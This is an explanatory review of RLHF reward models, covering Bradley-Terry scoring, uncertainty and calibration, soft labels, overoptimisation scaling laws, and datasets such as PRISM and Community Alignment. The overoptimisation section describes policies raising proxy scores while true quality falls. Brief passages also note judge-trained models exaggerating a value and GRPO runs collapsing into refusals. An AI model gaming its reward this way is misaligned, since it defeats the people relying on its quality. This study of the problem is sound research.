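# Reward models for uncertain and divided human preferences

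## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what one score leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its responses. Developers first fine-tune the model on written demonstrations. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred responses higher. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes this as the standard way to align language models with human preferences.

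The reward model gives each response a single number, which does not reflect how much data supports it. The standard method also assumes that everyone who supplied a choice judges quality on the same scale. Researchers have tried to fix these problems by attaching a margin of error to the score or by modelling the differences between people.

### How people label pairs

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses side by side and marks the better one. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with many language models, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The label shows only which of the two responses the person preferred, and in any pair both may be wrong or both right.

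Many interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Training usually keeps only the direction of the preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the statistical model, which covers only two outcomes. Developers who want to use the strength have mostly added hand-picked constants to the loss.

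### From choices to scores

That statistical model is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Every response has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score has meaning only in comparison with others.

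To build a reward model, as Lambert explains, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the response into one number. For each labelled pair they compute the loss

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores. It falls to 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Most developers make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

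### How the scores steer a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process can drive the policy into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore maximise

average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, typically the fine-tuned model. The constant τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one.

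Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the policy. The developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its divergence from the reference model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. A related method, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

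### One 60/40 split, two populations

Suppose 100 people each compare responses A and B once, and 60 choose A. Write d for the score difference r(A) − r(B). The total loss is

L(d) = −60 ln σ(d) − 40 ln σ(−d)

Its slope is 100σ(d) − 60, which reaches zero when σ(d) = 0.6. The fitted difference is therefore d = ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

Two different populations could produce these labels. In a divided population, 60 people firmly want A, 40 firmly want B, and each would give the same answer every time. In an indifferent population, everybody finds the responses nearly equal and picks A six times in ten, which also yields 60 votes for A on average. The loss depends only on the two vote counts, so at 60 to 40 it is the same function of d for both populations, with a minimum of 0.673 per comparison. A larger network or a million more labels of this kind would not make the two populations distinguishable.

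The difference between the indifferent and divided populations matters once a policy uses the scores. Best-of-n sampling between A and B returns A every time. Under the reinforcement learning objective, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either response ends up giving A 60% of the time if τ is 1, and 98% if τ is 0.1. Hardly anyone in the indifferent population loses by this, but in the divided population, always returning A gives 40 people in every 100 a response they firmly reject.

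Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two populations. People in the divided population would all repeat their first answer, while those in the indifferent population would do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But the standard loss pools the 200 labels into 120 for A and 80 for B, so the fitted reward difference is again 0.41. A reward model can use the repeated answers to separate the two cases only if the dataset has annotator identifiers, which show which answers came from the same person.

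### Three meanings of "uncertainty"

Papers on reward models use the word "uncertainty" to mean that people differ, that a person is inconsistent, or that the model has seen too little data.

Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found opposing preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Some of this disagreement has causes that a dataset could record, such as who the annotator is. Researchers call these causes hidden context when the dataset leaves them out.

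Inconsistency within a person is harder to measure because few datasets repeat a question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use stored facts about their users, ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". A person who picks a favourite 80% of the time would reach the same 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). Ten people are too few for a precise rate, though *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports inconsistent scores from the same annotators in two larger datasets. Statisticians often give each annotator a reliability β and write the choice probability as σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). The pooled data are ambiguous here too, because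 a score difference of 0.81 with β = 0.5 gives the same 60% as a difference of 0.41 with β = 1.

Disagreement and inconsistency together make up aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in the labels that more data of the same kind does not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is the reward model's uncertainty from limited training data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty estimates, describes the usual way to separate the two. Several models, or several plausible settings of one model, each predict the probability that people prefer A. The variance of those predictions is the epistemic part, and the average variance of the label under each prediction is the aleatoric part. If two models both predict 0.6, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.24. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.3, the average is still 0.6 and the total is still 0.24, but 0.09 of that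 total is now epistemic, and more training data should reduce that part.

| Extra data | People differ | A person is inconsistent | The model has too little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pairs, one label each | Remains | Remains | Shrinks |
| More annotators per pair | Measures the size of the split, not its cause | Measures the size of the split, not its cause | Shrinks for the pairs concerned |
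| Annotator identifiers | Allow a model to fit each person's tastes | Measurable if people repeat pairs | No direct help |

Adding annotators improves the estimate of a split slowly. For a pair that splits 60/40, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five votes and still 7 with 50. User identifiers let a model have parameters for each user, which makes part of the spread that looked random predictable, so that part no longer counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Those parameters need their own data, so epistemic uncertainty can rise.

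The Thurstone model, the main alternative to Bradley-Terry, treats each response's score as a draw from a normal distribution. The probability of preferring A to B is the probability that A's draw is higher than B's. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests reward models of this type, which output a mean and a standard deviation for each response.

### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration

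Researchers evaluate a reward model on comparisons held back from training. Pairwise accuracy, which RewardUQ and some other papers call the win rate, is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response people chose. Negative log-likelihood is the training loss computed on the same held-out comparisons. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693.

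Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures it by sorting predictions into bins, for example all those between 0.6 and 0.7, and computing

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Two reward models can each rank 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly but assign different probabilities. In every pair, one might give a probability of 0.70 to the response it scores higher, while the other gives 0.95.

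| | Model predicting 0.70 | Model predicting 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.611 | 0.935 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |

The model predicting 0.95 assigns the data a lower likelihood than a coin toss would, although it has learned the ranking as well as the other model. Its score differences are 2.94 and the other model's are 0.85, so dividing all its scores by about 3.5 would make the two models equal on every line. This would not affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, but it would affect reinforcement learning, where dividing the scores has the same effect as raising τ.

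Two details can make a calibration figure misleading. One is that preference datasets usually store the chosen response first, so the "observed frequency" is 100% in every bin unless the evaluator also adds each pair in reverse order, as RewardUQ does. The other is that standard ECE treats the majority vote as the correct label, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out. A classifier that predicts 62% when 62% of people chose a label therefore counts as underconfident, even though it matches the human split.

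### Soft labels

A soft label is the fraction of annotators who preferred a response. If three of five chose A, the label is p = 0.6 and the loss becomes

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

with its minimum at d = 0.41. A majority vote would set p to 1, and the loss would then keep falling as d grew, which pushes the model towards certainty about a pair that split the annotators. Entering the five votes as five separate comparisons gives exactly five times the soft-label loss. Soft labels therefore recover something that the majority vote destroyed, and they contain no more than the raw votes did. They also inherit the ambiguity of the 60/40 example. (Some developers use the same term for a probability that they assign by hand to one annotator's strength of preference, such as 0.95 for the strongest grade. Afsharrad and colleagues call such values arbitrary.)

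*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels across machine learning. It argues that where annotators disagree systematically, the distribution of their answers estimates the true label probabilities far better than any single vote, so training on that distribution improves calibration. The size of the benefit is disputed. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* notes that earlier studies lacked a systematic comparison with label smoothing, which softens every label by a fixed amount and requires no extra annotation. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compared retraining on label distributions with adjusting the outputs of a finished classifier of cyberbullying severity. Adjustment produced most of the improvement. Retraining then closed about a tenth of the remaining gap, and its gains were similarly small on two other text datasets. These results come from text classifiers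 and apply only partly to reward models, because retraining can change how a reward model ranks responses, while rescaling its outputs can only correct its probabilities.

### Overoptimisation

A policy that pursues an imperfect score will at some point gain score without gaining quality. Overoptimisation is the name for this: the reward model's score rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a substitute for human judges. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and the experimenters optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. With d now standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

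R(d) = d(α − βd)

which climbs, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. They chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it held when they went on to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. More comparisons produced higher gold scores and less decline, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping early would have done, a finding that Gao and colleagues thought might depend on their training settings.

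Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived the first clear formula for how far more data helps. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so divergence beyond about log M adds no achievable gain and risks overoptimisation. Even in the most favourable version of their bound, 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raise the ceiling by only 37%. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Plain log M did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

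In both studies, a single gold model stood in for all the annotators and labeled the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, but they drew it from the Bradley-Terry model around one set of gold scores. This simulates people who share the same tastes but judge inconsistently. A divided population has no single gold score to plot until someone decides how to weigh the 60 people against the 40.

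## PRISM, Community Alignment and the other public datasets

A reward model can learn about disagreement only if its training data recorded it. Researchers need to know which answers came from the same person to tell a divided population from an indifferent one, and they need several people's judgments of the same pair of responses to measure how people split over it. Most public preference datasets allow at most one of these analyses. PRISM, from a team led at Oxford, allows the first, and Community Alignment, from Meta, allows both for part of its data.

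### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the online work platform Prolific. Two subsamples approximately match the US and UK censuses by age, ethnicity and gender, and 33 smaller national studies supplied the rest. The whole sample still skews white, Western and educated. (An unrelated reward-learning method from 2025 is also called PRISM.)

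Participants first completed a survey in which they gave their demographics, described their values in their own words and wrote the instructions they would want an AI model to follow. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Agreement with the user's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so people differed a good deal on whether a model should share their values.

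Each participant then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to their values and two on something controversial in their community. The participant began each conversation by writing a prompt, and up to four models from a pool of 21 replied in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the interface recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The model whose reply scored highest continued the conversation, and from the second turn on the participant rated two replies sampled from that model. These later replies were more similar to each other than the first-turn replies, and their scores were closer together. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated responses.

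In PRISM, a pseudonymous identifier links every rating to the person's survey, so researchers can fit parameters to individuals or test whether a profile predicts choices. Profiles may predict choices poorly, since Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important in the survey and those they later gave as reasons for preferring a model. However, the choice of topics and the task design may have weakened these correlations.

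Preferences between models also varied across groups. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three randomly chosen models, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the regional differences may be noise, since rankings also varied between random samples of 100 participants.

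PRISM's main limitation is that participants wrote their own prompts, so each set of responses has ratings from only one person. If one person dislikes a model's answers about abortion and another likes its recipes, either the people or the topics could explain the difference. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for clusters of near-identical prompts, such as those from seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such clusters. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) illustrates disagreement in PRISM with a single response that scores 85 from one user and 40 from another, but PRISM's design does not collect two people's ratings of the same response, so such comparisons must rely on similar prompts.

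PRISM's other limitation is that it has little data per person, about 18 turns on average. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset's published split and had a median of 15 held-out pairs for each of 1,029 people. With 15 pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Over all 15,754 held-out pairs, the standard error is about 0.4 points if the pairs are treated as independent. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to test whether per-user parameters help on average, but not whether they help a particular person.

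### Turning ratings into pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss is computed on pairs of replies, but PRISM contains ratings of individual replies. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings because researchers can convert them into rankings, but not the reverse. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) forms every possible pair of replies and drops pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%. For example, if a participant rates four replies 85, 70, 64 and 20, there are six possible pairs, and the pair rated 70 and 64 is dropped. *P-GenRM* (2026), a later personalised reward model, uses the same conversion.

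Converting ratings to pairs makes the dataset look larger. An opening turn with four replies gives six pairs and a later turn gives one, so PRISM contains at most 8,011 × 6 + 19,161 = 67,227 pairs, or 45 per person. The six pairs from an opening turn carry no more information than one ranking of four responses. They also cannot contradict each other, because someone who rated A above B and B above C must have rated A above C. The converted data therefore lack the contradictions that sometimes appear when people judge pairs one at a time. Because pairs from the same turn share responses, a random split would put the same text in both training and test data. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by holding out whole turns.

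Converting ratings to pairs discards the strength of preference, since 85 against 20 gets the same label as 85 against 70. Dropping near-ties also removes the clearest evidence of indifference, so a reward model may learn to predict more decisive preferences than people have. On the other hand, pairs remove differences in how people use the slider. A participant who rates everything between 60 and 80 can produce the same order as one who uses the whole range. The 10% threshold undoes part of this benefit, because it discards more pairs from the first participant. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy keep the strength of preference by training first on pairs and then on the ratings themselves, but their model then has to account for how each person uses the scale.

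Ryan and colleagues filter the pairs further for their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench. They keep users with at least five pairs, ask GPT-4o-mini which prompts leave room for personal taste, and retain only pairs on which five language-model judges disagree strongly. This leaves 723 people with a median of 22 pairs each. The filter is meant to remove pairs that few people would disagree about and that a global reward model can get right, such as Liu and colleagues' example about South Africa's president. The remaining pairs are much harder. Llama 3.3 70B, given no information about the user, chose correctly 54% of the time. Some pairs may be hard because tastes differ and others because the responses are nearly equal. Accuracy on the filtered set is not comparable with accuracy on the whole of PRISM.

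Data processing mistakes can matter even more than filters. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe, a per-user reward method, stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists. A model could pick out the rejected response by its brackets and quotation marks.

A result "on PRISM" can also rest on the choices of very few people, or on simulated choices. *EXACT* (2026), which tests ways of adapting a model's output to a user, samples ten users with about 20 pairs each. Even if all 200 pairs served as test data, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% would be 3.5 percentage points. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, selected six users who each had more than 50 pairs. Because human datasets had too few examples to train a reliable reference reward model for each person, they also had GPT-4 play invented personas and label an average of 7,645 examples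 per persona. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses real participants' profiles in its PRISM experiment but simulates their choices. GPT-4o played the 1,500 participants based on their survey traits and supplied about 110,000 preferences.

### Comparing 15,000 people with 21 models

PRISM's 21 models should have offered people a wide choice of answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models offer such a choice. Their survey, which preceded the Community Alignment dataset, compared the answers people wanted with the answers models gave.

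The researchers began with 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" For 70% of these, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual choice), and the second from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, diversity, participation). The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write responses from different perspectives, then selected by hand one near each end of the dimension and one that was balanced. They added the model's default reply as a fourth option.

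The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Every participant saw 20 prompts and picked one of four responses to each. A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0. Averaging over prompts gave each person one score per dimension.

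Next, 21 models answered the same prompts freely. A judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response and coded it on the same scale. The judge was right on 80 to 91% of the hand-labelled responses, depending on language and dimension. The researchers averaged each model's codes over all prompts and repeated the process 20 times. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter of the chart. People's scores spread around the centre in every country, with a substantial share in each quarter. People differed widely within countries, and the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries.

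Zhang and colleagues calculated the 41% figure by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. On at least one dimension, the other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any model did on average. The figure describes average leanings and does not mean people liked 41% of the models' answers.

The exact number is uncertain because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone picked the default Llama reply, which happened in 61% of US choices and 35% of Indian ones. That reply usually leaned towards self-expression, and including it moves people's scores closer to the models', although many participants in each country still lean towards survival values.

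Excluding the default choices also leaves few answers behind each score. About seven of the twenty prompts cover each dimension, and a typical US participant would have fewer than three answers left on each. Someone choosing at random among the three curated responses would then get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance alone would spread people across all four quarters, and the 41% figure is not corrected for this. The evidence that the models share a leaning is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many people fall outside it.

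### Why independent samples hide disagreement

In most preference datasets, one or more models generate each candidate reply without reference to the others. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If every candidate is secular, both groups have to choose on other grounds, perhaps tone or length, and their labels may look alike.

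A simple reward function shows what the data then lack. Suppose a person's score for a response is

r = a × clarity + b × religious content

If both responses have the same religious content, b cancels out of the score difference, so the loss does not depend on b. More annotators, more pairs of this kind or a full set of identifiers would not help estimate b.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by drawing four responses to each of their survey prompts and calculating coverage, the share of these sets in which at least one response expresses a given value. Average coverage across the models was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. If each response expresses a value with probability q, the chance that at least one of four independent responses expresses it is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. Coverage of 15% therefore corresponds to a q of about 4%, assuming q is the same for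 every prompt. At that rate, reaching 60% coverage would take about 23 independent responses, while annotators usually see four. Drawing from several models helps little if they all have a similar q, and raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not consistently raise coverage.

Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely to appear once the set contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues do this by prompting a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one output, so it can make each one differ from those before it. Mean coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, even though the prompt didn't specify any particular values.

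### The effect on four alignment methods

More varied candidate responses should make it easier to train a policy towards a particular value. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the opening prompts in PRISM, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They compared three sources of candidates: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, negatively correlated samples from the same model, and PRISM's original responses from 21 models. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge chose the response that expressed it most, so the training data contained no human preferences.

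They then applied four methods to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Prompt steering puts ten chosen responses into the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt, here with the judge supplying the reward. The same judge finally compared each adapted model with the original. These are its win rates for DPO on the larger model, where 50% means no change:

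| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Negatively correlated candidates gave win rates of 55 to 96% across the three methods that change the model's weights. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, which the models already tended to express. Steering by prompt produced smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues say the improvement held for every method and value, but the smaller model, when steered towards survival values, won only 42.8% of comparisons when prompted with negatively correlated examples, against 49.4% when prompted with the original PRISM responses.

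The judge agreed with hand labels on 85.8% of 120 PRISM comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78.3% for the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue that these disagreements matter little because they are testing whether a policy can learn the judge's preferences at all, and they used the same judge for all three sources of candidates. That argument justifies comparing the columns with each other, but the win rates still don't estimate what people would prefer, and a model could win by exaggerating a value at the expense of being useful.

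The GRPO results are harder to interpret than the DPO results. Some GRPO runs collapsed into refusals, so the researchers tuned the KL penalty separately for each setting. In four of the eight combinations of model size and value, the penalty was four to eight times weaker with negatively correlated candidates than with independent samples from the same model, which let the policy move further from the reference model. DPO used the same penalty for all three candidate sources and also produced large gains.

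In each run, the judge acted as a single annotator with one fixed value. The experiment shows that independent samples often lack the contrasts needed to learn that value, but not that a reward model trained on a mixed population would learn which people hold which value.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Community Alignment applies this sampling method to human choices. Its 3,603 annotators were recruited through a data-labelling company in 2025. They live in the same five countries as the survey participants but are a separate group. Eldagla and colleagues describe the dataset as a 15,000-participant study, but that is the size of the survey. The annotators made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English.

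In each comparison, an annotator picked the best of four responses written by Llama 3.3 70B. In the first turn, three of the responses were negatively correlated and one was a default response. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. Annotators used both prepared prompts and their own. They were asked to follow their personal opinion, and they explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

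Picking one of four responses produces three pairs, each matching the chosen response with a rejected one. It doesn't show how the annotator would rank the three rejected responses, but PRISM's ratings would. The median annotator made 67 of these choices, which gives about 200 pairs. Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language annotators with at least 50 usable pairs, and the median in their sample of 200 people was 225 pairs.

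At least ten people judged the same four responses for 2,582 of the prompts. With ten votes, the standard error of a 60/40 split is still 15 percentage points, so a single prompt gives only a rough soft label. Researchers can learn more by using many prompts to test whether people who disagree on one also disagree on others. If people were indifferent between the responses, there would be no such pattern. Researchers can therefore look for stable differences without asking anyone the same question twice, but they cannot measure how often a person would repeat an answer.

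The researchers chose candidate responses that would differ in values, so people probably disagree about them more often than about an ordinary chatbot's replies. Responses written to contrast with each other may also differ from those a policy produces during training, so a reward model trained on them could be less reliable on the policy's responses. One model generated all the candidates, so any perspective that rarely appears in its output, even when it is prompted for variety, is also rare in the data.

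The annotators are also not a representative sample of the five countries. They all needed some English, because the instructions and explanations were in English. In India 69% were men, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Zhang and colleagues built a subset of 2,215 annotators that comes within ten percentage points of target proportions for age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

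### PersonalLLM's simulated users

Simulation removes the shortage of data per person. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight responses, each from a different strong model, to 10,402 open-ended prompts. Ten existing reward models scored every response. A simulated user i is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for a response y to a prompt x is

Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁RM₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ₁₀RM₁₀(x, y)

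The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and a parameter α controls how they are drawn. When α is very small, almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the population consists of about ten types. When α is large, the weights even out and users become alike.

The populations Zollo and colleagues analysed were more varied than those from a common alternative, in which a model scores responses on behalf of a person described to it. In Zollo and colleagues' populations, a majority of users preferred the same response on about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% for the described personas. They say that they do not claim to depict human behaviour faithfully.

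The formula limits how these users can differ. If all ten reward models prefer A to B, so does every simulated user. Users always choose the response with the higher score, so they never contradict themselves, and ten weights describe each of them completely. Many per-user reward models also represent a person as a weighted mix of a few shared scores. These methods share PersonalLLM's structure by construction, so their success on it does not show that human preferences have the same structure.

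### Which questions each dataset can answer

Two older datasets appear in many of the experiments on uncertainty. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. TL;DR contains judgements of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. In the table, the details for HH-RLHF come from Zhang and colleagues, those for TL;DR from *EXACT*, and the numbers of labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 from *Diverging Preferences*. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

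| Dataset | Who labelled | Identifiers | Labels per item | Comparisons per person | Source of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 people, with most labels from 28 | No | 1 | About 1,470 on average, very uneven | Language models |
| TL;DR | People | Yes | – | Uneven; some have 20–100 | Language models |
| MultiPref | People | – | 4 | – | Language models |
| HelpSteer2 | People | – | 3–5 | – | Language models |
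| HelpSteer3 | People | – | – | – | Language models |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users, mixed from 10 reward models | Yes | One per simulated user | Up to 9,402 training prompts | 8 language models |
| PRISM | 1,500 people | Yes | 1 | Median 19 turns | 21 language models, then the person's favourite |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Median 67 choices among four | Llama 3.3 70B, mostly negatively correlated |

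Researchers can use HH-RLHF to train a global reward model and test how well it predicts new choices. But each pair has only one label and no annotator identifier, so they cannot tell whether a mismatch between label and prediction reflects an unusual taste, a careless moment or an error in the model. If a method reports high uncertainty on a pair, they also have no second label to check it against. TL;DR includes worker identifiers, so researchers can fit parameters to individual annotators, at least those with many labels, but only for preferences about summaries.

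Researchers can use MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to test soft labels and distributional reward models by comparing predicted probabilities with actual votes. They cannot tell from the vote counts alone why annotators disagreed or whether the same people would disagree elsewhere.

Researchers can use PersonalLLM to test whether a method recovers known differences and how many examples it needs, but not to establish whether people differ in that way. They can use PRISM to test whether a person's earlier ratings or survey answers help predict later ratings on subjects that person chose. PRISM does not provide the vote split for a pair, so it cannot be used to check calibration against human disagreement.

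Community Alignment can be used to study both individual prediction and vote splits on the prompts where its annotators overlap. A method has a better chance of finding stable individual differences there than on PRISM, because each person makes more choices and the candidate responses were selected to differ. If the method finds none, that result would still depend on how it represents responses and whether those representations preserve the differences that people care about.

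## What annotators' disagreement consists of

When four people compare the same two responses and disagree, they may have different tastes or have read the request differently. Some may have had no real preference and picked a response only because the task required one. The reason matters to a developer because fitting parameters to each person makes sense if their tastes differ, but only fits noise if they were guessing.

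Researchers differ on how much of the disagreement each explanation accounts for. *Diverging Preferences* attributes most of it to differences in taste and interpretation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels do not record a settled preference.

### Ten causes of split votes

For *Diverging Preferences*, researchers from several universities, the Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that had been available only with aggregated labels. MultiPref's annotators either chose one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between two responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They also included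 the high-disagreement pairs that the original HelpSteer2 release had left out.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The rule excludes many pairs that annotators found nearly equal, although one firm vote is enough to keep a pair with opposing votes in the count.

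The researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then independently coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. They agreed moderately on the exact set of causes (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
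|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
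| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes of disagreement. Length was the most common cause. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Some requests were ambiguous, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One model responded by describing itself as a robust database, and the other produced a command prompt. The percentages are approximate, since a share of 20% has a standard error of 4 points with 100 pairs and 6 points with 50.

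*Diverging Preferences* concludes that individual tastes, rather than annotators' mistakes, cause most disagreement. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) build on this result in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that dataset builders should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, release every annotator's labels and recruit annotators as carefully as a survey recruits respondents. They distinguish legitimate disagreement from annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click, and cite the taxonomy in *Diverging Preferences* as evidence that annotation error alone explains fewer than 25% of disagreements.

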